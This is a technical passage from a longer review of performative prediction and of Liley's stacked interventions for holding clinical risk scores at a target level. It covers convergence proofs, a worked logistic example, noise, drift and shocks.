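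Neither condition involves the target level. With k = 2 in the running example, the score of 0.47 is performatively stable because it matches the true risk it leads to, but the doctors want a risk of 0.2. Choosing the optimal score would not solve this. With k = 8 and squared loss, the optimal score is about 0.39, which leads to a true risk of about 0.24. This happens to be closer to the target than the stable value of 0.34, because an outcome with a risk of 0.24 is easier to predict. Favoring predictable outcomes can also leave people at higher risk, as the coin with negative feedback shows.

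### Measuring the change in predictions

Perdomo and colleagues require the loss to be strongly convex in the parameters, which rules out neural networks. Two networks with very different parameters can also give the same predictions, and people react only to the predictions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measure the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the prediction, as squared loss is for any kind of model.

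In exchange, Mofakhami and colleagues need a stricter limit on how the population changes. They replace the earth mover's distance with the chi-squared divergence, which compares how common each kind of data point is in the two populations. This divergence is finite only if neither population contains kinds of people who are absent from the other. They show that the earth mover's distance would not be enough by giving an example in which retraining alternates between two models no matter how low the sensitivity is.

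Their own simulation uses the same credit data and a different reaction. The bank rejects an applicant with a probability equal to the predicted value plus a constant δ. A rejected applicant tries again with the changeable covariates of another person picked at random. Predictions lie between 0 and 1 − δ, so the model has less influence on the rejection probability when δ is larger. For neural networks, the theory guarantees that retraining converges when δ is above about 0.67, but only to somewhere near the stable predictions. How near depends on how well the network can approximate them. In the simulation, small networks settled when δ was 0.7 or 0.9, as the theory predicts.

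Khorsandi and colleagues later removed a constant from this convergence condition by measuring the difference in predictions on the population that the current model produces. They proved that the resulting limit of 1 is exact for refitting on the latest data alone, so mixing in the previous round's data, which raises the limit to about 1.15, is a real improvement. They also proved convergence of the same kind for longer averages, but two rounds gave the best guarantee, and there is a bound on what any mixture of past data can achieve.

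### When only some people react

Retraining converges more easily if part of the data does not depend on the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) treat the population as a mixture in which a share q comes from a source the model does not affect. The contraction factor becomes (1 − q)εB/γ. A factor of 1.5 when everybody reacts falls to 0.9 when 40% of the data come from the unaffected source, so retraining converges.

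The unaffected source may change over time, for instance with the seasons or the economy, and the stable model then moves with it. Lee and Zrnic add up the extra loss from using the retrained model each round instead of that round's stable model. This total is at most a constant multiple of the starting distance plus the total distance the stable model has moved. Retraining therefore follows slow changes better than sudden ones.

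A mixture makes the score more stable but can make it harder to interpret. Suppose that, in the running example with k = 8, doctors use the score for only half of the people with this record. The analysts refit on everyone together, so the new score is halfway between the native risk of 0.6 and h(old score). The score settles at 0.41 instead of cycling, as it did under full replacement. But the true risk is 0.22 for the people whose doctors use the score and 0.6 for the others, so the score is wrong for both groups.

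### Finding a stable model can be hard

When εB/γ is above 1, ordinary retraining may fail even though a stable model exists, and other algorithms are unlikely to find one efficiently in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists know of no efficient algorithm for finding one in general games and doubt that such an algorithm exists. The result holds even for squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model's parameters.

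The argument recasts other problems as retraining problems. Let T be any function whose fixed point is hard to find. With squared loss, let the average outcome be (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), where λ is a small positive number. Refitting then moves the model a small step towards T(θ), and the model is stable only if T(θ) = θ. An algorithm that found stable models would therefore also find fixed points of T. With a small λ, the sensitivity of this population is barely above 1, but the algorithm then has to find the stable model more precisely to solve the original problem.

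Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any method that learns about the population through refits needs exponentially many refits in the worst case. They give an efficient algorithm that succeeds in a narrow band just above 1, where retraining may fail.

The difficulty comes from having many parameters that affect one another. For a single record with a continuous h, analysts can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving an interval. They try the middle score, observe whether the true risk is above or below it, and keep the half that must contain a fixed point. Ten trials narrow the range from 1 to less than 0.001, however steep h is. At the general practice, though, each trial would take a year and expose patients to a score chosen as an experiment.

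### What retraining keeps

Hardt examines what remains in the model when feedback is strong. In the linear rule with coefficient β, Hardt calls the part that does not depend on the prediction the stable signal. On a video platform, for example, the stable signal is a video's quality. The feedback arises because the platform shows videos with a high predicted watch time more prominently, which makes people watch them for longer.

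If β is 3, ordinary retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. A penalty on large predictions can stop this for any positive β. With a penalty δ of 6, each refit multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 3/7, and the predictions settle at a quarter of the stable signal. Actual watch times are then seven times the predicted ones, but the predictions still rank the videos correctly by quality. Hardt proves that rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each refit also recovers this ranking when the feedback is positive and equally strong for all videos. This holds even if the feedback also changes which videos people see, as long as every kind of video still appears.

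Putting scores in the correct order is enough for a platform that only ranks videos, but a doctor who compares a score with a target level also needs its value to be correct. A penalty makes that value too low. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that adding a penalty just to force convergence may remove the stable models that analysts want.

The order of the scores can change if some people respond differently from others. Hardt allows β to vary with the covariates, and without a penalty each person's prediction then settles at their stable signal divided by 1 − β. Suppose one patient has a stable signal of 0.6 and responds well to care, with β = −0.8, while another has a stable signal of 0.4 and care makes no difference, so β = 0. Their scores settle at 0.33 and 0.40. The patient who benefits from care has the lower score, so doctors who treat the highest-scoring patients first would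 start with the one care doesn't help.

### Keeping an error rate at a chosen level

Some methods aim at a chosen error rate rather than a chosen level of true risk. In *Performative Risk Control* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues adjust only a cut-off and leave the model unchanged. In their credit example, the system automatically accepts applicants whose predicted chance of default is below the cut-off and sends the rest to a human. The error rate is the share of all applicants who are accepted automatically and then default. The bank wants to accept as many applicants as it can while keeping this rate below a limit.

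The bank starts with a cut-off of 0, which accepts nobody and causes no errors. It then raises the cut-off in steps, collecting new data after each one. A new cut-off is allowed only if

estimated error rate + sampling margin + τ × (rise in the cut-off) ≤ limit.

The estimated error rate is what the new cut-off would produce on the latest data. The sampling margin allows for chance, and the last term allows for applicants' reactions to the change. The bank stops when the steps become small. Li and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, every cut-off keeps the error rate within the limit and the last one brings it close to the limit. For this to hold, τ must be at least as large as the sensitivity of the error rate to the cut-off, which the bank usually does not know. If τ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is very large, the process takes many more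 rounds.

They tested the method on the same Kaggle data, with a limit of 0.3 and 2,000 applicants per round. Applicants could lower their predicted chance of default by 0.3 if that was enough to get them accepted. The sensitivity in this simulation was at most 1.38. The method stayed within the limit when τ was above 1.38, and also for some lower values, including 0.5.

Conformal prediction gives each person a set of possible outcomes, chosen so that the sets contain the true outcome at a fixed rate, say 90%. Analysts measure how far recent outcomes were from the predictions and find the distance that covers 90% of them. The method relies on new people resembling the recent ones, which fails if a new model changes the population. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, therefore retrain until the model is nearly stable, deploy it, and only then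 collect the data for the sets. Coverage at the stable model falls short of 90% by at most the sensitivity times the distance between the deployed model and the stable one.

Their sensitivity, L, bounds how much the probability of any event can change when the model changes by one unit, so it is not comparable with ε. In a simple model of lending, L is the effect of getting a loan on the chance of default, multiplied by a bound on the density of applicants' credit scores. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the coverage for every such population without sometimes giving a set that contains all possible outcomes. When L is below 1, the amount of data needed grows with L because feedback magnifies a small error in the estimated population into a larger error in the stable model. The amount is proportional to 1/(1 − L)², so it is four times what would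 be needed without feedback at L = 0.5 and a hundred times at L = 0.9.

In a test based on the Kaggle data, sets calibrated on old data fell well below 90% coverage as applicants manipulated their covariates more. Retraining and recalibrating kept coverage close to 90% but made the sets wider.

An error rate is how often a system makes mistakes across many people, while true risk is one person's chance of the outcome. The bank can meet its limit by sending risky applications to a human, but this does not make any applicant less likely to default. Similarly, a set containing both "admitted" and "not admitted" is always correct for a patient with a true risk of 0.6, but it does not change that risk.

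## How can repeated updating bring true risk to a chosen level?

Naive updating leaves most people's true risk away from the target, and neither partial replacement nor pooling fixes this. To hold true risk at the target, doctors have to keep giving the help that brought it there, even when the latest figures look fine. Liley (2021), in *Stacking interventions for equitable outcomes*, proposes that doctors keep every earlier score and act on all of them in order, while analysts fit each new score to the risk that remains.

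### Keeping the old scores

In the general practice, stacked interventions would work like this:

1. In epoch 0, doctors have no score. In December, analysts fit the first one, which estimates native risk.
2. In epoch 1, doctors act on the first score. In December, analysts fit a second score to the January covariates and the year's outcomes. It estimates the risk that remains after doctors have acted on the first score.
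3. In epoch 2, doctors act on the first score, then treat the second score as the patient's current risk and act again. The third score estimates the risk that remains after both rounds.
4. Each later epoch adds one more score in the same way.

Naive updating produces the same second score as stacking but discards the first, even though the second is correct only for patients whose doctors have already acted on the first. Stacking keeps both scores, so doctors use each one under the conditions in which analysts fitted it.

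Let x₀ be the covariates on the January record and xₙ the covariates after doctors have acted on n scores. Each score adds one step:

xₙ₊₁ = g(sₙ, xₙ),

where sₙ estimates f(xₙ), the true risk after n scores. Because each epoch starts afresh, doctors have to repeat the first n steps every year before they add another.

All the scores use the January record. If a doctor lowers a dose because of the first score and then enters the lower dose into the calculator for the second, the second score describes a patient who was already on the lower dose in January.

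Liley suggests that doctors act on the first score at a patient's first appointment, on the second at the next appointment, and so on. Doctors would never have to act against their own judgement, because every score is an estimate of the patient's risk at that point. Liley describes how this might work for QRISK, which estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and for SPARRA, which estimates the risk of emergency admission for nearly everyone in Scotland. The organisations that produce these scores would release the old versions together with the new one.

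The list of scores grows with every update, so analysts would occasionally have to start again with a new first score, as Liley acknowledges. The theory also assumes that the outcome comes after the last action, but a patient may end up in hospital between appointments.

Analysts need only the January covariates and the outcomes. They do not have to know what the doctors did, and they often could not work it out from these data. Liley gives an example in which the risk depends only on the sum of two covariates. If treatment lowers one covariate and raises the other by the same amount, the risk stays the same, so analysts cannot tell from the outcomes how large the change was.

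The method first appeared under the name "successive adjuvancy" in a preprint of Liley and colleagues' paper on naive updating, but the published version leaves it out. Liley posted a fuller theory in October 2021 and revised it in August 2022.

### The running example with stacked scores

In the running example, each time doctors act on a score, the person's log-odds fall by k × (score − 0.2) from their level after the previous score. The table shows true risk after doctors have acted on a given number of scores. Each value is also the next score in the stack.

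| Scores acted on | k = 2 | k = 8 | k = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

With k = 2, the first score lowers true risk to 0.40, just as under naive updating. If doctors then used only the new score of 0.40, the risk would rise to 0.50. With stacking, they act on the score of 0.60 first and then on the score of 0.40, which lowers the risk to 0.31. Each further score brings the risk closer to 0.2.

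With k = 8, a strength at which naive updating never settles, stacking also overshoots at first, lowering the risk to 0.06. But the second score is below the target, so doctors undo part of what they did in response to the first, and after four scores the risk is 0.20. The risk approaches the target even faster with k = 6.25, reaching 0.199 after three scores.

With k = 14, the risk ends up alternating between 0.08 and 0.32 because the doctors move it in the right direction each time, but too far.

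Liley and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for people with one changeable covariate. Risk rises with this covariate, so each level of risk corresponds to exactly one value of the covariate, f⁻¹(r). After doctors act on a correct score of r, the new risk is

h₂(r) = f(g(r, f⁻¹(r))).

Here, doctors' response starts from the covariate that corresponds to the current risk, whereas under naive updating it always starts from the covariate on the January record. Doctors leave the covariate unchanged only when the current risk is at the target, so the target is the only fixed point of h₂, whatever a person's native risk.

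According to the theorem, true risk converges to the target if the slope of h₂ is between −1 and 1 throughout some interval that contains the target and that the scores enter. The function h₂ must also map this interval into itself, a condition missing from the theorem. Otherwise an overshoot could carry the risk out of the interval to where the slope is steeper.

Unlike the rule for naive updating, h₂ can rise in some places and fall in others, so risk can follow more complicated patterns than a two-value cycle. When Liley and colleagues simulated stacking with a target of 0.5 and a response they had also used for naive updating, some people's risk behaved chaotically. In this simulation, the log-odds are the sum of a fixed and a changeable covariate, and doctors can change the changeable one more when it is high. A person with a very low fixed covariate reaches a risk of 0.5 only when the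 changeable covariate is high, which is where doctors make the largest changes. If the fixed covariate is below about −3.9, the slope of h₂ at the target is below −1, and the risk cannot settle there. With a gentler response, everyone's risk converged to the target, at different speeds.

### What the theory assumes

Liley later extended the theory to any number of covariates. The main results assume that the score is an oracle and that there is no drift, meaning f and g stay the same from year to year. They also assume that the response always leads to covariates that a person could have.

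The most important assumption is that interventions are well-intentioned. Let t be the target level. When the score s is above t, acting on it must lower the person's risk by at least a certain amount:

q(risk before) − q(risk after) ≥ γ × (s − t).

When s is below t, acting on it must raise q(risk) by at least γ × (t − s), and when s equals t, the risk must stay the same. Here γ is a positive number and q is an increasing function that sets the scale for measuring the change. In the running example, q gives the log-odds, γ is k, and the change always equals the required minimum.

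The scale matters because a risk of 0.001 cannot fall by much as a probability, although its log-odds can fall by any amount. The assumption also requires that doctors can always do something more for a patient with a high score. Liley mentions a case that breaks this assumption, a patient with a risk of 80% whom no intervention can help. Every new score would again be 80%, and each would lead to another round of useless treatment.

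The assumption sets a minimum size for the change but no maximum.

### Where true risk can settle

Suppose first that the response is deterministic, so the same score always has the same effect on people with the same covariates. Let rₙ be a person's true risk after doctors have acted on n scores. Since the score is an oracle, the next score is also rₙ. Liley's proof then goes as follows:

1. If rₙ is above the target, the next score lowers q(risk) by at least γ(rₙ − t), so the risk falls. If rₙ is below the target, the risk rises.
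2. Suppose that the risk converged to some level L above the target. Each new score would still lower q(risk) by at least γ(L − t). But the changes in a sequence that converges must shrink to zero, so this is impossible. The same argument excludes any level below the target. If true risk converges, it therefore converges to the target.
3. If true risk stayed above the target from some point on, it would fall with every new score. A sequence that keeps falling but never passes a fixed level converges, and by step 2 it would converge to the target. The same holds for a risk that stays below. A risk that does not converge must therefore keep crossing the target.
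4. After each crossing, the risk is at its furthest from the target on that side, because the next score moves it back. In the long run, true risk therefore cannot go above the highest level that one score can reach from below the target, or below the lowest level that one score can reach from above it.

Liley describes this result as "almost-convergence". How much it guarantees depends on the largest possible overshoot. When k is below about 4.4 in the running example, no score overshoots the target from any starting point. Both bounds then equal 0.2, and the proof shows that the risk converges.

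With k = 8, the bounds are 0.03 and 0.21, even though the risk converges. The lower bound is so low because it covers a person whose current risk is 0.85, for whom the next score causes a very large overshoot. Once the risk can no longer exceed 0.21, an overshoot from 0.21 goes only to about 0.197. Applying the argument repeatedly narrows the range to the single value 0.2. With k = 14, the bounds are 0.0005 and 0.32, and true risk keeps returning to 0.32.

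### Why the right direction is not enough

Let D be the gap between a person's current log-odds and the log-odds of the target. Acting on a correct score of r changes D to D − k(r − 0.2). If m stands for (r − 0.2)/D, this becomes

new D = (1 − km) × D.

The number m is the average steepness of the logistic curve between the person's current position and the target, so it is between 0 and 1/4. A well-intentioned response keeps the factor 1 − km below 1. To bring the person closer to the target, the factor must also be above −1, so the correction must be less than twice the gap. Liley's assumption does not ensure this.

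Close to the target, m is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the factor is 1 − 0.16k. If k is below 6.25, the factor is positive and the risk approaches the target from one side. If k is between 6.25 and 12.5, the risk overshoots the target, but by less each time. If k is above 12.5, each overshoot near the target is larger than the gap before it, so the risk cannot settle there. For a general target t, this upper limit on k is 2/(t(1 − t)).

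The same equation appears in game theory. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) study drivers who choose between two roads each day based on the previous day's congestion. The share of drivers on the first road corresponds to true risk, and the share at which both roads are equally fast corresponds to the target. When the first road is too crowded, drivers have good reason to switch, but they all react at once. If traffic is heavy enough, so many switch that the other road becomes the crowded one.

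A separate analysis by Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2018), *Family of chaotic maps from game theory*, gives the limit on k as 2/(t(1 − t)). They conjectured that below this limit, every starting point strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the target. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) notes that this has since been proved. The risk can converge even if its gap from the target grows at some steps. With k = 12, the first score takes the person with a native risk of 0.6 from 1.8 above the target in log-odds to 3.0 below it, but the risk eventually converges. If k is below about 8.9, the gap in log-odds shrinks with every score from any starting point.

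For the person in the example, naive updating fails when k reaches about 4.18, while stacking works up to a response about three times as strong. Naive updating replaces the whole correction with each new score, so an error in one year leads to a completely different amount of care in the next. In a stack, each new score only adjusts the existing correction.

Chotibut and colleagues prove that, for every target other than 0.5, the risk can become chaotic if k is far enough above the limit. They show that some starting risk then rises after one score but is below its starting level after three. A theorem of Li and Yorke implies that, in this case, there are cycles of every length and starting points from which the risk never follows a regular pattern. In the running example, a k of 21 is enough, because a risk of 0.06 rises to about 0.55 after one score and is back below 0.06 after three.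 If the target is exactly 0.5, the risk either converges or approaches a two-value cycle, however large k is.

At still higher values of k, regular cycles can return. Bielawski and colleagues state that for a target of 1/5 and a large enough k, almost every starting point leads to a cycle of five steps. With k = 50, the true risk in such a cycle is about 0.99 in one year and below 0.01 in the other four. The doctors' response is still well-intentioned, because it lowers the risk after the year at 0.99 and raises it after each of the other four.

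A response can also be too strong only near the target. In one of Liley's examples, doctors change each covariate by the cube root of the difference between the score and the target. The cube root of 0.001 is 0.1, so even a tiny difference leads to a noticeable change in care. This response always overshoots for people close enough to the target, however mild it is for people far from it. In the running example, subtracting the cube root of the difference from the log-odds eventually makes the risk alternate between about 0.18 and 0.22.

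### Why the steady gap disappears

Adding up all the steps in the running example gives the person's log-odds after n scores:

log-odds = 0.405 − k × [(r₀ − 0.2) + (r₁ − 0.2) + … + (rₙ₋₁ − 0.2)].

Each term in the square brackets is a past error, the amount by which true risk was above or below the target. Under naive updating, the brackets contain only the latest score minus 0.2. In a stack, the correction depends on the sum of all past errors. When the risk reaches the target, the newest score adds nothing to the sum, but the older scores still lead to the same care as before.

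Engineers call this integral control. A heater with an integral controller adds up the shortfall in temperature over time and produces heat according to the total. Once the room reaches the right temperature, the total stops growing and the heater keeps producing the heat the room needs. If the total settles, the gap between the actual and desired temperatures must have shrunk to zero.

We can also use the sum to work out how much correction the person needs. Their log-odds have to fall from 0.405 to −1.386, a drop of 1.79, so with k = 2 the errors must add up to about 0.90. A single score would have to be 0.2 + 0.90 = 1.10 to have the same effect. Since a probability can't exceed 1, no single score could bring the person to the target at this response strength. Stacking spreads the correction over many scores, each between 0 and 1.

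Integral control keeps the long-run average of true risk at the target even when the risk never settles. Chotibut and colleagues prove this for every value of k and every starting risk strictly between 0 and 1. The log-odds stay within a limited range, so the sum of the errors does too. The average error is that sum divided by the number of years, so it shrinks towards zero as the years pass. With k = 14, for example, risk alternates between 0.08 and 0.32, which average to the target of 0.2.

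Even when the average risk is at the target, patients with this record face a higher risk in a bad year. The fluctuation can also be costly for the hospital. Bielawski and colleagues prove that if a cost rises more and more steeply with the fluctuating quantity, the long-run average cost is at least as high as it would be if that quantity stayed at the target. A ward that is overwhelmed one year and empty for the next four has the right number of patients on average, but it may need far more staff in the bad year than a ward with steady admissions.

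### When the same score leads to different actions

Doctors respond to the same score in different ways, and not all patients follow medical advice. People with the same January record therefore have different covariates after the first round. The next score uses only the January record, so it gives them all the same estimate, which is their average risk.

Liley's second theorem covers this case. Interventions now need to be well-intentioned only on average, meaning that a score above the target lowers the average risk of the people who receive it. The proof is the same, with average risk in place of each person's own risk. If average risk converges, it converges to the target. Otherwise, it stays within bounds set by how far it can overshoot.

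In Liley's example, doctors change each covariate by a random amount that has the wrong sign a third of the time. The changes still lower average risk when the score is too high, and the simulated risks eventually stayed within the bounds.

The theorem concerns the average risk of people with the same record, and individual risks can still differ from the target. Suppose that half of the people with a certain record have a native risk of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, because of something not in the record. The first score is 0.6 for all of them. If doctors respond with k = 2 and lower everyone's log-odds by the same amount, average risk converges to 0.2, but the first half end up with a risk of about 0.37 and the second half about 0.03. Since everyone's score is then 0.2, the doctors have no reason to change anything.

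Liley also simulated stacking for 10,000 people whose doctors could influence their smoking, diet, alcohol use and ten medicines. Each score predicted whether a person would need hospital or other secondary care during the year, using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Liley divided the people into nine groups by age and medical history and gave each group its own target risk, from 21% to 34%. After twenty scores, people's risks were much closer to their group's target but still varied.

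This simulation broke two of the theory's assumptions. The scores contained errors, and doctors eventually could not lower some people's risk any further, for example because those people had already stopped smoking. The results suggest that stacking can work roughly as intended even when the assumptions do not quite hold. But Liley chose how the simulated doctors responded, so the results do not show whether real doctors' responses are well-intentioned or small enough.

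### Do the covariates settle too?

True risk can settle while treatment keeps changing. Suppose two drugs have the same effect on risk, and doctors switch a patient from one to the other whenever the score differs at all from the target. If true risk gets ever closer to the target of 0.2 without reaching it, the doctors switch the drug at every step of the stack.

Liley gives a condition that would rule this out when the response is deterministic. Let T(x) = g(f(x), x) be the covariates that result when doctors act on a correct score for someone with covariates x. Stacking applies T repeatedly. If T is a contraction on a closed set of covariates that it maps into itself, the covariates converge by Banach's theorem.

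This is true, but the condition can rarely hold when there are several covariates. Doctors don't change the covariates of people whose risk equals the target, so every combination of covariates with that risk is a fixed point of T. With two covariates, these combinations usually form a curve, but a contraction has only one fixed point. T can therefore be a contraction only on a set that meets the curve at a single point, such as the line along which doctors move a particular person.

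For example, let the log-odds be x₁ + x₂, and let doctors lower both covariates by (k/2) × (score − 0.2). One patient starts at (0.41, 0) and another at (0, 0.41), so both have a native risk of 0.6. With k = 2, the first patient's covariates converge to (−0.49, −0.90) and the second's to (−0.90, −0.49). Both patients reach the target, but the distance between their covariates never changes because they receive the same treatment. T is therefore not a contraction on any set that contains both patients, even though everyone's covariates converge.

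Liley also states that T is a contraction if its partial derivatives are all between 0 and 1. This is not correct for several covariates. Suppose that x₁ raises the risk and x₂ lowers it, that the risk is at the target when the two are equal, and that doctors replace both with their average. All four partial derivatives of T then equal 1/2. But people at (0, 0) and (1, 1) are already at the target and stay where they are, so T does not bring them closer together. To check for a contraction, analysts need to bound how much T can stretch a distance in any direction, which depends on all the partial derivatives together.

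Liley's third theorem gives a more useful condition, because it looks at the gap between risk and target instead of the distance between people. It requires that each new score shrink this gap, measured on the scale q, by at least a fixed proportion. It also requires that the changes in the covariates be at most proportional to the gap. Suppose that each score multiplies the gap by at most c, where c is below 1, and that each step moves the covariates by at most C times the gap. The total distance that the covariates can ever move is then at most

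C × first gap × (1 + c + c² + …) = C × first gap/(1 − c).

Since this total is finite, the covariates must settle. They settle at a point on the curve where the risk equals the target, and which point depends on where the person started. The two patients in the example above meet this condition with k = 2, because each score shrinks their gap in log-odds by at least 32%.

When responses are random, the theorem requires both the average size of the changes and their variance to be at most proportional to the gap. The limit on the average size is enough by itself, because it makes the expected total movement finite. The distribution of the covariates among people who started with the same record converges, but two of these people can still end up with different treatments.

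Liley tested the theorem by simulating two random responses over 1,000 epochs. The distribution of the covariates settled when the changes were proportional to the gap, but not when they were proportional to its cube root, because the cube-root changes remained large compared with the gap however small it became.

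## Does convergence survive noisy estimates and a changing world?

The proof that stacked interventions bring true risk towards the target assumes that every score is exact and that the relation between covariates and outcome does not drift over time. Real scores contain errors, and Liley remarks that there is little reason to update a score in a system without drift. Liley therefore relaxes each assumption separately, with one theorem that allows errors but no drift and another that allows drift but no errors. Neither theorem covers both together, as a real hospital would need.

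### Scores with errors

True risk cannot settle at a single value when the scores are noisy, because each new score has a new random error. Liley proves that, under two conditions, a risk far enough from the target moves back towards it on average.

One condition is that the fitted score, averaged over all the samples of patients analysts might have fitted it to, must be on the same side of the target as the true risk. If true risk is r and the target is t, the average score must also be at least λ|r − t| away from t. With λ = 1/4 and a target of 0.2, a person whose true risk is 0.6 needs an average score of at least 0.3.

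The other condition is that random errors must roughly cancel out. Suppose the score is 0.1 too high in half of the samples and 0.1 too low in the rest. If the relationship between score and true risk were a straight line, the effects of the extra help and the missing help would balance exactly. On a curve they do not, and d is the most this can change the average risk. For the first score of 0.6 in the running example, errors of this size change the average risk by about 0.001 with k = 2 and 0.016 with k = 8. Halving the errors, which takes about four times as many patients, cuts the change to about a quarter. Liley calls this condition "δ-almost convexity", but it limits curvature in both directions, so the relationship must be close to a straight line.

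Let γ again be the strength of the intervention, so that acting on a score of s above the target lowers risk by at least γ(s − t). For a person whose true risk r is above the target, the proof is short:

1. The average score is above the target by at least λ(r − t).
2. Acting on that average score would lower the risk by at least γλ(r − t).
3. Random variation in the score can cancel at most d of this.

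The risk therefore falls on average if r is more than d/(γλ) above the target. The same argument works in reverse below the target.

In a simulation with a target of 0.2, Liley fitted each score to only 100 people and put d at 0.015, λ at 1/4 and γ at about 1. The interval then extends 0.015/(1 × 1/4) = 0.06 on either side of the target, from 0.14 to 0.26. If a person's risk is 0.36, which is 0.10 above the interval, the next score should lower it by at least 0.025 on average. In the simulation, risks outside the interval moved back towards it on average, though a score can still push someone's risk out of the interval by chance.

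The figure of 0.06 depends on a doubtful value of γ. The proof measures the fall in risk as a probability, although the definition of a well-intentioned intervention allows other scales, such as log-odds. On the probability scale, the required fall is impossible for someone whose risk is already near zero. If their risk is 0.001 and their score is 0.9, the risk would have to fall by 0.7γ, so γ could be at most about 0.0014. Limiting the theorem to a range of risks would fix this problem. With k = 2, for example, a correct score lowers any risk between 0.2 and 0.9 by at least 0.3 times its distance from the target.

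Liley's drift simulation uses the same response and sets γ at about 0.3 in log-odds. The logistic curve's slope is never more than 1/4, so this is at most 0.075 as a probability. The interval would then extend 0.8 on either side of the target and include every possible risk above it. The theorem does not explain why the simulated risks behaved well.

### Why errors fade

Errors do not accumulate in a stack, because analysts fit each new score to outcomes that already include the effects of earlier mistakes. Suppose the first score in the running example, with k = 2, is 0.4 instead of 0.6 and all later scores are correct. True risk is 0.50, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.25 after the first four scores, compared with 0.40, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.24 without the mistake. Doctors still act on the wrong score every year, but the later scores compensate for its effect.

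If every score contains a new error, true risk varies more when doctors respond more strongly to the scores. Near the target, each score multiplies the existing gap in log-odds by 1 − 0.16k, where k is the response strength, and adds k times the new error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, true risk eventually varies around the target with a standard deviation of about 0.02 when k = 2 and 0.07 when k = 8. With a weaker response, true risk takes longer to reach the target, but the errors average out over more scores.

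Repeated updating does not correct an error that recurs every year. Suppose the target is 0.20 and hospital records miss a fifth of all admissions. A true risk of 0.25 then produces a score of 0.20, and doctors add no further help. The condition on λ excludes this case because it requires anyone whose true risk is above the target to have an average score above it too. Fitting the score to more patients would not help, because their records would have the same gaps.

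Statisticians have begun to measure sampling error under naive updating. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) tests how often confidence regions contain the values they should. Its simulation is based on student achievement data, with 2,000 new observations after each deployment. Liley's theorem gives only the average direction in which risk moves, so a hospital could not use it to calculate a confidence region for true risk.

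### Slow drift

To model drift, Liley lets the risk function change every epoch but assumes that it stays within a distance a of one fixed function, measured here in log-odds. Any two such functions are then within 2a of each other, so drift can raise a person's log-odds by at most 2a between epochs. Acting on a correct score of r lowers the log-odds by at least γ(r − t). The risk therefore falls whenever it is more than 2a/γ above the target t. Liley's simulation has a = 0.005 and γ of about 0.3, which gives a margin of about 0.03 on either side of the target.

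As before, a strong response can carry the risk across this interval and out the other side. By the theorem, risk therefore either converges to an edge of the interval or eventually stays within wider bounds that allow for the largest overshoot. The printed formula for these bounds is wrong because it calculates the lowest possible risk from people who start low and the highest from people who start high, when an overshoot comes from the opposite side. Swapping the two groups makes the formula agree with Liley's result for a world without drift.

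Liley concedes that the theorem is not reassuring about steady long-term drift, because a function that keeps moving in one direction eventually leaves any fixed band. But a small change to the argument covers this case. If drift changes the log-odds by at most c per year, and the response stays well-intentioned under each year's risk function, then the risk falls whenever it is more than c/γ above the target, however far the function has moved in total.

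In the running example with k = 2, if the person's native log-odds rise by 0.1 every year, true risk settles at 0.25. Each new score is then 0.05 above the target, and in response doctors add just enough extra help to offset that year's rise. But the total help has to keep growing, and doctors will eventually have nothing left to add.

Some real systems drift slowly. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) fitted a model to Scottish records up to May 2014, tested it at five dates between May 2015 and May 2017, and found no significant loss of performance. But Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues cite a sepsis score that increasingly overestimated risk during the COVID-19 pandemic.

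### Sudden shocks

Stacking can also recover from an abrupt change if the world then stays fairly stable for long enough. Liley proves this as a corollary of the drift theorem. After each shock, the stack corrects the new gap just as it corrected the original one. Suppose the person in the running example has reached the target when a new hazard raises their log-odds by 1. With k = 2, their risk jumps to 0.40, and the next three scores lower it to 0.31, 0.27 and 0.24.

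Recovery is slower if the shock makes the old help unnecessary. Suppose a new vaccine lowers the same person's native risk from 0.6 to 0.2. Doctors still act on all the old scores, starting with the 0.6, and together these actions lower the risk to 0.04. The next scores are below the target, so doctors gradually withdraw the help, but after seven more scores the risk has risen only to 0.16. Meanwhile, the patient receives years of unnecessary treatment, with its side effects and costs.

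This example also undermines Liley's point that doctors never have to act against their own judgement. After the vaccine arrives, a doctor who knows about it has to treat a patient whose risk is 0.2 as if that risk were 0.6.

Liley simulated three shocks over 200 epochs. Each shock gave the three covariates new random weights, so a covariate that had raised the risk could now lower it. True risk recovered each time, but the simulation made recovery easier in two ways. The doctors knew immediately which direction of change would now lower the risk. Liley also capped the covariates because the combined effect of many outdated scores would otherwise have taken many epochs to undo. The shocks were about 50 epochs apart, or about 50 years for a score updated annually.

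### Ten thousand simulated patients

Liley's simulation of primary care, with its nine groups and separate targets, tests stacking with imperfect scores but no drift. Diet and alcohol use are on scales from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and smoking and the ten medicines are either present or absent. True risk is a logistic function of these covariates and four fixed ones (age, sex, deprivation and medical history). The scores come from random forests, so their form differs from that of the true function.

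The target is lowest for people aged 40 or under with the shortest medical histories and highest for people over 70 with the longest. The theory holds with a different target for each group as long as treatment cannot move anyone into another group.

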